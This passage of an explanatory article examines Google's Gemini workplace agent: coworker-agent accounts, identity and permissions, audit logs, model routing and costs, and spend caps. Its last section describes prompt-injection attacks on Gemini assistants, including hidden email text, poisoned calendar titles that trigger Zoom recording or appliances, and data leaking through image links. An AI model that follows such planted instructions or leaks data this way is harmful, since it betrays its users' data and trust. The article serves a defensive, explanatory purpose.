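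The ability to act makes both problems worse. An agent that reads an old price list and answers a question has misinformed one person. If it also updates Salesforce, the old prices spread to the company's official records, much as Tom's old budget figure spread to the October update. (An attacker could also plant a document with malicious instructions for the agent to find, which needs separate defences.)

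One remedy is to give the agent fewer files. Thomas describes an agent from AODocs that answers only from the latest validated versions of controlled documents, such as operating procedures and legal policies. Someone has to validate those documents, and the agent can't answer questions about anything else. Those limits seem worth accepting for questions about prices, salaries and the definition of a sale. The agent would be much less useful for the manager's request for "the latest" on the online shop, because the news about the delay was in an email that nobody would have validated.

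## Agents with their own email address and account

What an agent can open also depends on whose account it uses. In the examples so far, the agent worked for one employee and could open whatever she could. A coworker agent uses its own account instead.

At a company that uses company.com, a coworker agent gets an email address ending in @agents.company.com. *Agentes compañeros Gemini* (Blanco, 2026) reports that Google also announced a Workspace account for the agent, with a calendar, Drive storage and an entry in the company directory. Google says colleagues can mention the agent in Chat or in a comment on a document, and that its edits appear under its own name. People outside the company, such as suppliers, can tell that the sender is software if they notice "agents" in the address.

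Google described separate accounts only for coworker agents, and at launch it had not said whether other agents would have them. The headline of Hale's report, about Gemini Agents getting "their own Gmail account", gives the impression that every agent gets one. An agent that prepares one employee's project update can use that employee's account, and a sub-agent that runs for only a few minutes has little need for its own calendar.

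### One request, two designs

Suppose Anna runs the online shop project. The payment supplier has confirmed the delay, so she asks an agent to change the opening date in the launch schedule to 17 November and tell the team. The table follows her request through both designs. (The example is hypothetical, and the last row is an inference from how such accounts generally work.)

| Stage | The agent uses Anna's permissions | The agent has its own account |
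|---|---|---|
| Getting access | Anna signs in and agrees that the agent may use her files | An administrator creates the account, and Anna shares the project folder with its address |
| Finding the schedule | The agent can search everything Anna can open, within the limits of her consent | The agent can search the project folder and anything else colleagues have shared with it |
| Changing the date | The document's history normally shows Anna's name | The history shows the agent's name |
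| Telling the team | The email comes from Anna | The email comes from the agent |
| After Anna leaves | The agent loses its access when the company closes her account | The agent keeps its account and continues |

In the first design, when Anna consents, the agent gets a token that lets it act for her until the token expires or somebody revokes it. This usually happens through OAuth, a widely used standard for giving one program limited access to an account in another. Google Cloud's *Agent Identity overview* gives the example of an agent that opens a user's Jira tasks.

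Borrowed permissions work well as long as Anna is the only person who can use the agent. They become risky when she adds it to a group chat, because her colleagues can then ask questions that it answers with her access. Blanco retells a story from a developers' blog about a product manager who gave a chat plugin full access to his Drive. Hours later, an engineer asked for a weekly summary, and the assistant included part of a confidential draft about the manager's own salary and bonus. Blanco warns that outsiders cannot verify the story but finds the mechanism credible. He seems right, because an assistant that uses one person's permissions to answer another person's question can leak information without malfunctioning.

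A separate account limits what the agent can find. It can't see Anna's notes on a colleague's performance because she never shared them. But she has to think about what the agent needs, and if she forgets to share the folder with the supplier's emails, it may report an old date as if it were current.

The designs also fail differently when Anna leaves. If the agent used her permissions, a weekly report that six people rely on may stop when the company closes her account. A coworker agent keeps running, but people may forget what it is for. In *What's new in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* (Clark, 2026), Kishor Patil of the retailer Best Buy describes the same problem with older software accounts: "orphaned service accounts, unclear ownership, and permissions that kept growing over time". A coworker agent without an owner would be an orphaned service account that can also send email. Google's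 documentation of agent identities does not cover an employee's departure, so a company should name an owner for each coworker agent and appoint a new one when that person leaves.

### How Google verifies an agent

An email address helps people recognise an agent, but it is weak evidence for a database that has to decide whether to open a table. For that, Google has Agent Identity, which gives each agent a credential that other software can check. On 29 July, Clark, a director of product management at Google, announced its general availability, along with that of Agent Gateway, a checkpoint for agents' traffic, and Agent Registry, a catalogue of agents and tools. (Forrester had listed agent identity as generally available in April, but Google's own date is the safer one.)

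Google documents this system for agents on its developer platform, in Gemini Enterprise and on Cloud Run, a service for running programs. It has not explained how the credential relates to a coworker agent's Workspace account. The two may be linked, but closing one may not close the other.

When a developer deploys an agent, Google Cloud assigns it an identifier based on SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying software. The identifier looks like a long web address and contains the organisation number, project number, location and agent ID. The agent also receives an X.509 digital certificate, the type that secure websites use. The certificate ties the identifier to a public key, and the agent uses the matching private key to prove that the certificate is its own without revealing that key. Google calls the identity "attested" because the platform that runs the agent confirms it. An agent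 can't get another agent's identity by taking its name. Each certificate is valid for 24 hours, and Google replaces it automatically.

To use another Google Cloud service, the agent requests a token that works only with the agent's certificate. A thief who copies the token to another computer gets an error. Developers can turn off this protection, for example to let several agents share a token, but Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* strongly discourages doing so.

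Services outside Google often need a password, an API key or an employee's OAuth token. A component called the auth manager stores these credentials. When a company uses it with Agent Gateway and Gemini Enterprise, the auth manager encrypts the employee's credential and the gateway decrypts it, so the agent never handles the unencrypted version. An attacker who tricks the agent into revealing everything it has read should therefore not get the employee's token for a service such as Jira.

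**Granting permission.** An agent that has proved its identity still needs permission to act. Administrators grant it through Identity and Access Management (IAM), Google Cloud's permissions system. Google Cloud's *What's new in IAM* describes agents as a new type of principal, or holder of permissions, distinct from people. Google Cloud suggests giving all agents in a project the basic permissions, such as writing logs, and granting access to data one agent at a time. An administrator can also set a boundary that keeps an agent to certain resources, even if someone later grants it too much access by mistake.

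**Checking each request.** When the launch agent tries to update a Jira task through an MCP server, the request goes to the gateway, which looks up the server in the registry and checks the agent's identity and permissions. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Gateway overview*, the gateway blocks unregistered tools by default and allows traffic only to resources that an administrator has explicitly authorised. Rules can distinguish read-only tools from those that can also write, so the launch agent could be allowed to view tasks but not close them. Rules this detailed work only for MCP traffic, because the gateway can't identify which tool an agent is calling over other connections.

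Identity-Aware Proxy enforces these rules, according to Google Cloud's *IAP for agents overview*. Administrators can run it in a trial mode that records violations without blocking them. This is worth doing first because connecting a gateway to a Gemini Enterprise app sends all existing agent traffic through it at once, as Google Cloud's *Route Gemini Enterprise traffic through Agent Gateway* warns. A missing rule could stop every agent in the company from reaching Jira. If nobody turns the trial mode off, however, requests that the company meant to block will be recorded but still go through.

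The registry may also be incomplete. Google Cloud says the registry automatically adds supported agents only from the project where the company runs it. Someone has to manually add agents from other projects or other companies' clouds. The registry's count is therefore best treated as the minimum number of agents the company has.

An administrator can withdraw a single permission from an agent or delete the agent. Clark writes that Agent Identity manages the identity's lifecycle automatically "to eliminate dormant credentials". This is true of the certificates, which expire within a day, but not of the permissions. Google Cloud cautions that a deleted agent's permissions stay in the company's policies as inactive entries, which somebody has to remove. A replacement agent gets a new identifier, even if it has the same name and code, and starts without the old agent's permissions. Setting it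 up again is inconvenient, but the new agent can't inherit unreviewed access.

### Which person gave the order

Anna's two designs also produce different logs. If a company enables logging, Google Cloud records both the agent and the user when the agent acts on a user's behalf, but only the agent when it acts on its own authority.

A coworker agent with its own account seems to belong in the second group. If the same rule applies, the log would show that the launch agent changed the schedule at 14:05 on Wednesday, but not that Anna had asked for the change. Google has not published an example of a coworker agent's log, so this is an inference from the developer product.

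In simple cases, the missing name is easy to find. Anna gave the instruction in a comment on the schedule, and the comment shows her name. But suppose her colleague Ben had asked the agent in Chat that morning to move the opening to 24 November, and the agent had also read an email from the supplier proposing the 17th. The agent might have followed Anna, or it might have rejected Ben's date because of the email. An investigator would have to compare the times of the three messages with the time of the edit and guess. If the task ran for several days and involved several sub-agents, the guess could easily be wrong.

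Clark promises "non-repudiable auditing of all agent actions". In security, non-repudiation means that a record is strong enough to stop someone from later denying an action. The certificate makes it hard to argue that some other program changed the schedule, but it isn't evidence of whether Anna or Ben gave the order. The gateway probably won't provide that evidence either, because with Gemini Enterprise it controls only what agents send out and doesn't support checking the requests they receive.

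A better record would number each assignment and include the requester's name, the original message and every action that followed. Companies in the preview can check whether Google keeps such a record by having two employees give a coworker agent conflicting instructions, then asking an administrator to work out from the logs who caused the result.

They could also combine the two designs, because Agent Identity supports both kinds of authority. The launch agent could read the schedule with its own permissions and use Anna's when it closes a task in Jira or changes an order. The log would then contain her name for the actions most likely to cause a dispute. This takes more setup, and the agent can't finish those steps if Anna's consent has expired while she is on holiday. These drawbacks seem acceptable for changes to official records.

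### Whether the agent sees only what colleagues share

Blanco quotes Google's claim that coworker agents "only have access to the context that you or your team members provide". Nobody outside Google has published a test of this, but Google's documentation and the way shared folders normally work show where a company could look for exceptions.

According to Google's *Control access to Gemini Enterprise agents*, the default administrator settings let employees use these agents and let the agents request access to any Workspace data. The page isn't about coworker accounts, and a request still needs somebody's approval or an existing permission, but a company that wants strict limits has to set them. An administrator can turn off agents in general and then allow only the launch agent, because the setting for an individual agent overrides the general one.

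Google also has three levels of access for individual work agents. A trusted agent can access all Workspace services, an agent at the middle level can access only the types of data the administrator selects, and a blocked agent can't use any Google data. Since May, administrators have been able to see settings like these together in the AI control center, a part of the Admin console. Google's *Securely manage AI and agent access to Workspace data* (2026) introduced the control center along with more detailed auditing.

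At launch, Google did not say whether administrators could switch off individual services for a coworker agent. An agent that only maintains a schedule doesn't need email, and without it the agent couldn't send a supplier the wrong date. The middle level comes close to offering that control, but it limits which data an agent can request rather than removing the mailbox from the agent's account. Google also did not say whether each coworker agent would need an extra Workspace licence, and it does not appear to have answered either question since.

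When Anna shares the project folder with the agent, it can normally also open whatever colleagues add later, such as a supplier's contract saved there in December. It is less clear whether the agent can open files shared with the whole company. The coworker agent is in the company directory, but Google hasn't said whether it counts as a member of the company for this purpose. If it does, it could open a salary spreadsheet that the personnel manager shared by mistake in 2022, even though nobody on Anna's team provided it. An administrator can check this in a few minutes by sharing a harmless file with the whole company and asking the agent to open it.

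Memory is harder to test. Suppose the finance and sales departments use the same coworker agent. Finance shares a folder containing a plan to close the Lisbon office in March and discusses the budget with the agent. A week later, a sales manager asks it to book the Lisbon office for a customer event in April.

A sales manager asks the agent to book an April event at an office that will have closed by then. The closure is recorded in a finance folder she can't open, but the agent may have stored it in its memory. If it tells her the office will be closed, it reveals a secret to the sales department. If it says only that April is unsuitable, she will ask why. If it books the event without comment, it keeps the secret but wastes her time. A tactful human colleague would suggest speaking to finance before booking anything, though that would also hint at the closure.

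Google's claim would still be true in all three cases, because finance did provide the context. The claim covers only what goes into the agent, not what it may tell other people. Drive's permission checks don't help, since they apply only when the agent opens a file. If finance stopped sharing the folder after the event request, that wouldn't help either unless the agent also deleted what it learned there.

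Finance could tell the agent to keep the plan confidential. Blanco considers it fragile to protect private files by asking an assistant to ignore them, because the infrastructure doesn't enforce a written instruction, and the same objection applies to memory. It would be safer for the software to check whether the person asking may open the source of each memory. The agent could then plan finance's budget around the closure but have no access to that memory when it talks to sales. Google hasn't said whether coworker agents work this way.

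Until it does, the sensible choice is a separate coworker agent for each group that keeps secrets from the others. This loses some of the benefit of a shared agent, because finance and sales would have to pass information to each other themselves. A company that wants to share an agent anyway can test it by putting an invented project name in the finance folder, discussing it with the agent, and then asking about it from a sales account, both directly and through a related task such as the booking. It should repeat the test after finance stops sharing the folder. A leak would show that the agent doesn't reliably keep secrets between groups, but a few answers without a leak wouldn't prove that it does, because the agent may respond differently to another wording.

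### Microsoft's agent identities

Microsoft has taken a similar approach. In 2025 it introduced agent identities in Entra, its system for sign-in and permissions. A company can pair an agent's identity with a user account that has a mailbox. As with Google's coworker agents, the mailbox is for agents that work as members of a team, and an agent that only runs a task in the background doesn't need one.

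Many companies will need the two systems to work together, since Google offers its agent inside Microsoft 365. An agent's Google credential doesn't by itself give it access to anything at Microsoft. A technical guide from Microsoft describes an agent on Google Cloud that calls a budget service on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Two independent identity checks run in parallel, and the request goes through only if both succeed. The guide is for developers and doesn't cover coworker agents or their mailboxes, but a company that connects agents this way has to maintain permissions in two places. When it retires an agent, it should remove the agent's access at both Google and Microsoft. Otherwise, the leftover permissions that Google Cloud warns about will also remain at Microsoft, where the company's Google administrators may never check.

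## How it chooses models and what it costs

Google can replace an agent's model without changing the agent's name, memory or permissions. On 20 October, Google discontinued Gemini 2.5 Pro for Gemini Enterprise apps hosted in Canada and Japan. Agents there that had used it switched automatically to Gemini 3.5 Flash, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise release notes* (2026). Companies that had tested these agents before the switch had good reason to test them again.

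Google announced that from 26 October, new experiments in AlphaEvolve, its agent for improving algorithms, would run on Gemini 4 Argon unless the customer chose another model. The previous default, Gemini 3.8 Flash, was cheaper, so customers who had never chosen a model would pay more for new experiments.

### The models at launch and since

The Gemini agent launched with Flash, Argon and Claude, and Dotson reported that other private and open models would follow. Google has since added three more Gemini models to the Gemini Enterprise app. The table combines the release notes, Releasebot's *Gemini Enterprise Updates & Release Notes* (2026) and the December prices in Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Pricing*. Prices are per million tokens. (A token here is a unit of text, roughly a short word or part of one, and has nothing to do with the access tokens that prove an agent's identity.)

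| Model | In the app since | Default setting | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September | On | $0.75 | $3.75 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October | On from 27 October | $4.00 | $20.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | 15 October | Off | Separate price list | Separate price list |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November | Off | $4.00 | $20.00 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 12 November | Off | $1.50 | $7.50 |
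| Gemini 4 Neon | 18 November | Off | $3.00 | $15.00 |

Google has not confirmed that the Gemini agent can use every model in the app, though it probably can. Google is most likely to add models that it already hosts for developers. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) list xAI's Grok, Meta's Muse Spark and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash.

### Smart Routing

The agent chooses a model automatically, which Google calls Smart Routing. An administrator decides which models the agent may use, and the system estimates what a task needs and picks a permitted one. MediaPost's *Google Launches AI Agent For Enterprise Workflows* (2026) says the routing is also meant to control costs.

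Administrators can easily overlook the app's settings. If the agent follows those settings and a company never changes them, the router has little to choose from besides Flash and Argon. A job that would suit Hydrogen then goes to a model that is either weaker or more than twice as expensive.

Google has not disclosed how the system makes its estimate. It might classify each request before work begins, or start with a small model and switch to a larger one when the result looks poor. Google also has not published how often the router chooses badly, or how much of a drop in quality it allows for a lower price.

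Google's other products offer only hints about how the Gemini agent chooses models. *Choice and control*, a Google Cloud conference session, showed developers switching between models by changing a configuration, and presented this as the foundation for "future intelligent optimization". In November, Google added an Orchestrator to Antigravity, its coding tool. *Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen Turns Model Choice Into a Routing Decision* (Smith, 2026) explains that the Orchestrator sends tasks either to faster models that carry out steps or to stronger ones that reason. The Gemini agent may work the same way, but Google hasn't confirmed it.

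Any router that decides early can tell little from the request about how hard the job will be. "Prepare an update for Thursday" looks like a summary, and a router could reasonably give it to Flash. The hard part of the online shop update was noticing that the supplier's email contradicted the project plan, and nobody knew about the contradiction until the agent had read both. The length of the request or the job is a poor guide too. Renaming 400 files takes a long time but little thought. Answering "may we cancel this contract?" can take careful reasoning, though the question is only five words long.

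A router can also fail on work unlike the examples it learned from. Ong and colleagues (*RouteLLM*, 2024) trained routers on people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers. These routers did about as well as choosing a model at random on a set of multiple-choice exam questions, but adding a small number of labelled exam questions to the training data improved them considerably. An insurer whose requests are full of its own product codes could have the same problem, and a modest set of its own past jobs might fix it, if Google lets customers supply one.

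Google saves money when the router picks a small model for a customer on a flat subscription, but earns more when it picks a large one for a customer who pays by the token. Nothing suggests that Google biases the router either way, but customers can't check without knowing which model handled each job. Fernandez argues that routing is justified only if it improves something the company measures, such as quality, cost or response time. A company in the preview could run 100 of last month's finished jobs through the router and then through Argon alone, and have the people who did the original work compare the results without knowing which is which.

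### Where the data goes when Claude does the work

The choice of model can also affect where Google processes a company's data. Claude is available in the app's global location and in its American and European regions, but not in single-country regions. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google can store and process data within the United Kingdom. A British company that must keep its data in the country can therefore use Flash but not Claude.

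Some Gemini models can also send data out of the country. An administrator who turns on Neon for an app in a country that doesn't support it sees a warning that the traffic will go to Google's global endpoint, which does not guarantee a region. If the router then moves a job from Flash to Neon because the job looks hard, the data may leave the country, and the employee who requested the job has no reason to notice. Since 6 November, a company whose location policy forbids the global endpoint can no longer turn on these models. If one was already on, the administrator gets a warning and has to switch it off.

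Google promises in Google Workspace's *Turn Gemini Enterprise on or off for users* that a customer's prompts and outputs don't train Google's models "or models for any other customer". This wording may not cover Anthropic, which is a supplier here, not a customer. The Gemini Enterprise release notes also leave open whether Anthropic can see the prompts, how long anyone keeps them, and whether employees can tell when Smart Routing has chosen Claude. Employees who pick Claude from the app's menu know they are using it.

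For Google's developer tools, administrators accept the terms for Claude in Google's console and don't need an Anthropic account. Those terms are the first place to look for answers. Until a company has those answers, it loses little by leaving Claude off, since Argon is available for the same long jobs.

### One hundred jobs

Suppose a job takes the agent 20 steps. At each step the model reads 20,000 tokens on average, because the software sends it the goal and the earlier results again, and writes 1,000. The whole job uses 400,000 tokens of input and 20,000 of output. (The job is made up, but the prices are Google's standard ones for December 2026.)

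On Argon, the input costs 0.4 × $4.00 = $1.60 and the output 0.02 × $20.00 = $0.40, so the job costs $2.00. On Flash it costs $0.30 + $0.075 = $0.375. Now compare 100 such jobs sent to Argon with the same jobs split between the two models:

- All 100 on Argon: 100 × $2.00 = $200.00
- 70 on Flash and 30 on Argon: 70 × $0.375 + 30 × $2.00 = $86.25

The split saves 57%. If ten of the Flash jobs are too hard and the agent has to repeat them on Argon, the total rises to $106.25, still only a little over half the cost without the split. So the router can make a fair number of mistakes and still save money, as long as somebody notices them.

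The saving will shrink in January, when Flash's introductory price ends and the cost of a job on Flash rises from $0.375 to $0.75. The split will then cost $112.50. Argon's price already doubled on 1 December, when a promotion ended.

Several details of Google's price list could change these figures substantially. Google bills a model's reasoning as output, so a small model that reasons at length may lose some of its price advantage. Processing outside the global endpoint, such as in the European region, costs 10% more. A "deferred" tier on Argon halves the price of jobs that can wait, such as overnight work, but Google hasn't said whether the agent uses it.

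The biggest of these is caching. When the model rereads text, Google can reuse its earlier processing and charges $0.20 per million tokens on Argon instead of $4.00. If 300,000 of the job's 400,000 input tokens are repeats, the job costs $0.86 instead of $2.00.

Caching also makes it less attractive to change models partway through a job, because one model can't use another's cache. Suppose the last step of a job is easy and requires rereading 30,000 tokens and writing 1,000. If Argon has those 30,000 tokens in its cache, the step costs 2.6 cents. Flash, nominally the cheaper model, has to read everything afresh, which also costs 2.6 cents in December. In January, Flash will cost twice as much as Argon for that step. It is therefore better for a router to choose a model for a whole job, or for a sub-agent that starts with its own material, than to choose again at every step.

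### When the cheaper model costs more

These totals include failed attempts as well as successful ones, but a customer wants finished jobs. If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, the expected cost of a finished job is *c*/*p*. The agent always makes a first attempt, needs a second with probability 1 − *p*, a third with probability (1 − *p*)², and so on, so it makes 1/*p* attempts on average.

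The formula assumes that someone detects every failure and that attempts are independent, so a failed attempt doesn't make the next one more likely to fail.

If Argon succeeded in 90% of attempts, a hypothetical rate not measured on office work, each finished job would cost $2.00 / 0.9 = $2.22. Flash, at $0.375 per attempt, would be cheaper per finished job unless it succeeded less than 17% of the time, and few companies would keep using a model that unreliable.

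But someone has to check each attempt for failures. If an employee who costs $40 an hour spends three minutes on each check, that adds $2.00 to the cost of every attempt, including the successful ones.

| Model and success rate | Tokens only | With a $2.00 check of each attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Argon, 90% | $2.22 | $4.44 |
| Flash, 80% | $0.47 | $2.97 |
| Flash, 60% | $0.63 | $3.96 |
| Flash, 40% | $0.94 | $5.94 |
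| Flash, 15% | $2.50 | $15.83 |

When the cost of the check is included, Flash costs more than Argon if its success rate falls below about 53%. After the January price rise, that threshold will be about 62%. The longer the check takes, the closer the threshold gets to Argon's 90% success rate, because the employee's time costs far more than the tokens. For a job that takes half an hour to check, the company should mostly ignore the token price and use whichever model is right more often.

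The assumption of independence often fails. A 60% success rate could mean that Flash has a 60% chance at every job, or that it always completes 60 of the 100 jobs and never completes the other 40. In the second case, retrying wastes money, and the sensible policy is to try Flash once and send the failures to Argon. Including checks, the 100 attempts on Flash cost $237.50 and the 40 jobs on Argon cost about $178, which comes to about $4.15 per finished job. That is only 29 cents less than using Argon alone, and each of the 40 hard jobs takes longer because it starts with a failed attempt on Flash.

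Undetected failures are worse, and the formula can't account for them. The October sales report that used an outdated definition of a sale would have counted as a low-cost success.

### Why bills can rise while prices fall

Companies can pay less per token and still get larger bills if they use many more tokens. Suppose the price per token falls by 98%, and a company that used to ask a chatbot short questions of about 2,000 tokens each now gives an agent the job above, which takes 420,000. Each request uses 210 times as many tokens at a fiftieth of the price, so it costs 4.2 times as much as before. The company may find the extra cost worthwhile, since it gets a finished document instead of an answer.

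Google's own figures suggest that customers do use its models on this scale. Sundar Pichai told investors in July that nearly 500 cloud customers had each processed more than a trillion tokens in the past year, CIO Dive reported. At December's input prices, a trillion tokens would cost $750,000 on Flash and $4 million on Argon, before any discount. *Google targets AI cost efficiency with new FinOps features for Gemini Enterprise* (Kelly, 2026) described the cost controls Google announced for Gemini Enterprise in August as a response to surging AI costs.

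### What customers pay for the agent

Google offers the agent to Gemini Enterprise customers but has not published a price for coworker agents or for tasks that run for days. No price appears in the product updates that Releasebot collected from 3 to 20 November.

Google's pricing for Gemini Enterprise is the best available guide to what the agent costs. In the Standard and Plus editions, a company pays a fee for each user and gets a shared quota. When the quota runs out, employees can continue at pay-as-you-go rates if an administrator allows it. A separate edition has no licence fee, and companies pay only for what they use. Since 5 November, companies without an invoiced account have been able to buy prepaid credits for such usage.

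If Google applies these rules to the agent, one long job could use a noticeable share of a quota meant for a whole department. Since 22 October, administrators have been able to limit how much of the pool one person can use, but Google hasn't said whether a coworker agent counts as a person for this purpose. Routing a job to Claude also adds a charge under these rules, because Google bills for Claude in the app by use, whereas the same job on Argon would come out of the quota.

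### When a project reaches its limit

The August announcement included "hard monthly caps" on spending by a project, the unit in which Google Cloud groups a customer's services and bills. CFOtech Asia reported that Google sends email alerts at 50%, 80% and 100% of the budget and can pause the agents' calls to the models when a project reaches its cap. An administrator can then resume the work manually or let it continue at pay-as-you-go rates. Otherwise, usage resumes at the start of the next month, according to Google Cloud's *Configure pay-as-you-go usage above quota*.

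One cap covers the Gemini Enterprise app, the developer platform and coding tools such as Antigravity. Claude usage counts towards it too. If two departments share a project, a programmer in one who leaves coding agents running over a weekend could reach the cap and stop the sales department's agents on Monday morning. Giving each department its own project avoids this but means more budgets to manage.

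A pause does little harm to an agent that is only reading. Suppose instead that an agent is changing 40 prices in Salesforce and the project reaches its cap on 27 November, after the 25th change. Customers would then see 25 new prices and 15 old ones. Google Cloud's *Introducing Spend Caps* says that caps pause traffic "but leave your resources intact", so the files and any saved state should survive. But the agent may not resume at the 26th price when the cap lifts on 1 December. It may start again from the beginning, or somebody may have corrected the remaining prices by hand by then.

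The agent can't explain the problem either, because it can't write a message without a model. Google emails the billing administrators and project owners, who may not know that anyone was changing prices. The employee who assigned the job may hear nothing unless the surrounding software reports an error. Google seems aware of the general difficulty, since Kelly reports that Google promoted pay-as-you-go billing in August partly as a way to run agents without hitting a quota mid-task.

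Spending can also exceed a cap. On Google's separate service for developers, the Gemini API, caps take effect about ten minutes late and customers pay for the overrun, according to PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs*. Google hasn't given a figure for Gemini Enterprise, but it warns that prepaid balances may briefly drop below zero because it deducts credits after usage. According to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, each cap covers only one service in one project, and BigQuery can't have one, so a data analysis job can run up database charges that don't count towards the cap.

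A cap is still worth setting because a runaway agent can spend money all night. It works best as a last resort, set well above normal spending, with someone assigned to act on the 80% alert. For jobs that change records, the company should also have the agent prepare all 40 changes before applying them together. If the money runs out during preparation, all 40 prices in Salesforce stay the same, and customers aren't affected.

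## Attacks through email and shared documents

In an attack called prompt injection, somebody writes instructions into material that a language model will read, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. *NetInjectBench* (2026), a test for agents that manage computer networks, calls the attack indirect when the instructions arrive in outside content such as documents, web pages or support tickets. Indirect injection is the main danger for an office agent, because an outsider usually can't type into its chat window but may be able to send it an email.

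### Why a model follows instructions in an email

Before each step, the software combines the standing instructions, the employee's request, any relevant memories and whatever the agent has just opened into one text. Labels mark where each part came from, but the model processes the labels and the parts as one sequence of tokens. A sentence in an email can therefore have the same effect as a sentence from the employee.

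Databases had a similar weakness until programmers began to send the command and the customer's data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. Language models have no separate channel for data. Training makes a model more likely to ignore instructions in an email, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

Ignoring every request in an email wouldn't work either. In the online shop example, the payment supplier asked for two more weeks, and the agent was right to look for a new opening date. If the next email asks the agent to send the updated schedule to a new address, it could come from the supplier or from someone impersonating it, and the wording may be the same in both cases.

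Google doesn't expect to find a permanent fix for indirect prompt injection, according to Gavish (2026) in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*. Gavish adds that an attack may work even when the user has typed nothing, which matters for an agent that looks through an inbox on its own and suggests tasks.

### An agent with its own inbox

An injected instruction does the most damage when an agent can read outsiders' content, open private data and send information out. Security researchers call this combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing either of the last two capabilities limits the damage, because the attacker then has little to steal or can't get the data out of the company. *Google Workspace Gemini Agent Security Risks*, a rating by the security company Adversa AI, finds that Gemini for Workspace has all three capabilities.

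A mailbox alone exposes an agent to messages from strangers, gives it access to confidential ones and lets it send replies. Poehnelt, who used to work on Google Workspace, warns in *Protect Gmail AI Agents with Model Armor* that developers who connect a model to an inbox are treating the inbox as trusted, often without intending to. Poehnelt recommends treating it as untrusted.

Data can also leak through the web address of an image, without an email being sent. The address can contain private text, so if a program loads the image from an attacker's server, the server receives that text without anyone clicking. Google cleans links to prevent this, but Adversa AI reports that attackers have found ways around it.

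It is unclear whether outsiders can email a coworker agent by default, but they probably can, because an ordinary Workspace mailbox accepts outside mail unless an administrator restricts it. Google has been more careful about outgoing mail in Workspace Studio, though this is little evidence of what a coworker agent can receive. At Studio's launch in December 2025, Google (2025) planned to add email beyond a company's primary domain later and to tie it to the company's list of trusted domains. A company in the preview can test whether outside mail reaches the agent by writing to it from a private account.

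Blocking outside senders would help but would leave other routes open. Anna might forward the supplier's email to the launch agent, or a customer's complaint might reach the agent through Jira. An attacker needs only one of these routes, and the colleague who forwards the message may not notice anything wrong.

### Flaws in Google's assistants

Google has become more willing to treat these attacks as security problems. In an early case, researchers used hidden text in an email to make Gemini for Workspace display a message of their choice. Google marked the report "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)", according to HiddenLayer's *New Gemini for Workspace Vulnerability*.

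In a later case with a similar cause, an unnamed researcher put white text on a white background in an email, and Gemini's summary then included a fake security warning. iTnews' *Google Gemini for Workspace vulnerable to prompt injection attacks* reports that the researcher published the flaw through 0din, a bug bounty platform run by Mozilla. This time, a Google spokesperson said the company was putting some mitigations in place, according to Tom's Guide's *Google Gemini for Workspace has been exploited to send emails*.

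Both attacks still relied on a person believing a false message. Nassi, Cohen and Yair instead got Gemini-powered assistants to act, by hiding instructions in email subjects, calendar event titles and the names of shared files. When the user asked about their emails or events, the assistant could switch on a home appliance or start recording video of the user through Zoom. In June 2026, Fadilpašić reported in *Hackers could use poisoned WhatsApp and Slack notifications* that notifications on Android phones could also carry an injection.

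Nassi and colleagues describe one class of their attacks as short-term because it affects a single session. The Gemini agent's lasting memory could remove that limit. If the agent saved an injected instruction as one of Anna's preferences, later jobs and any sub-agents that share the memory would start with that instruction, even if Anna deleted the original email.

A 2026 flaw in Dialogflow CX, Google's platform for building chatbots, was an ordinary software vulnerability. SC Media's *Google Cloud Dialogflow CX vulnerability allowed AI agent hijacking* (2026) reports that an attacker who already had basic permissions could insert malicious code into one agent. Because all the agents in a project shared the environment that ran this code, the attacker could potentially control the others too. The security company Varonis found the flaw, and Google patched it between April and June.

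The patch fixed a specific mistake in the software. Prompt injection has no comparable fix, so Google uses several partial defences together.

### What Google says it uses

Google describes these defences in most detail for products related to the Gemini agent. Kurian says the agent has the same controls throughout Workspace, so it probably gets many of the protections in the first row below.

| Product | Defences Google describes |
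|---|---|
| Gemini in Workspace | Filters, link cleaning, rules about combining tools, user confirmation, training the model to ignore injected instructions |
| Workspace Studio | Filters, narrow permissions for each automated flow, approval before external email, protection for labelled files |
| Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform | Model Armor, which screens an agent's traffic, and a policy engine that checks actions before they run |
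| Coworker agents | A separate account with access only to what colleagues provide |

Companies in the preview should ask which of the first three rows apply to coworker agents, because an agent that waits for Anna's confirmation inside Gmail may behave differently when it runs overnight from its own mailbox.

### Filtering what the agent reads

A filter examines content and blocks whatever looks like an attack. Google says Gemini checks files for suspicious links or prompts before it processes a request that uses those files. Model Armor does similar work for developers, and Google Cloud has built it into Agent Gateway and its own MCP servers. *Defend against agentic risks with multi-layered protections in Google Workspace Studio* (Quinney, 2026) describes how Studio also compares the prompt, context and output throughout a run and stops the flow if outside content seems to have diverted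 it.

Filters sometimes block useful material. Google warns that if one of several emails looks malicious, Gemini may not summarise any of them. If the filter wrongly excluded the supplier's email about the delay, the agent would report that the shop opens on 3 November. Gemini notifies users when it has left something out for security reasons, but a busy employee could easily miss the notice.

Gavish reports that training Gemini on new attacks has lowered their success rate, but he gives no figures. Google measures a defence by running simulated attacks on Gmail, Docs and other programs with it on and then off. It also generates variants of known attacks, trains its filters on some and tests them on the rest. This is a sensible way to check that a filter recognises more than the exact wording it has seen, but it gives less assurance about completely new kinds of attack, because the training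 and test examples come from the same catalogue of known attacks.

Independent results are less encouraging. *NetInjectBench* notes that attackers have bypassed several existing defences by adapting to them. *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (2026) tested current defences in interactive settings and found them vulnerable. Looking for signs of an attack in the model's internal activity instead of its text was more robust. Google can do this with Gemini, but customers who reach the model only through Google's service can't.

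Attackers can also keep trying. If a hypothetical filter stopped 99% of attempts, and the attempts were independent, an attacker who sent 100 different emails would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Attackers may need to send the company fewer emails than that, because they can practise on their own account. Techniques also often transfer between models. Players of an online game called Tensor Trust wrote more than 563,000 attacks, and some of their strategies also worked on real applications, according to *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026).

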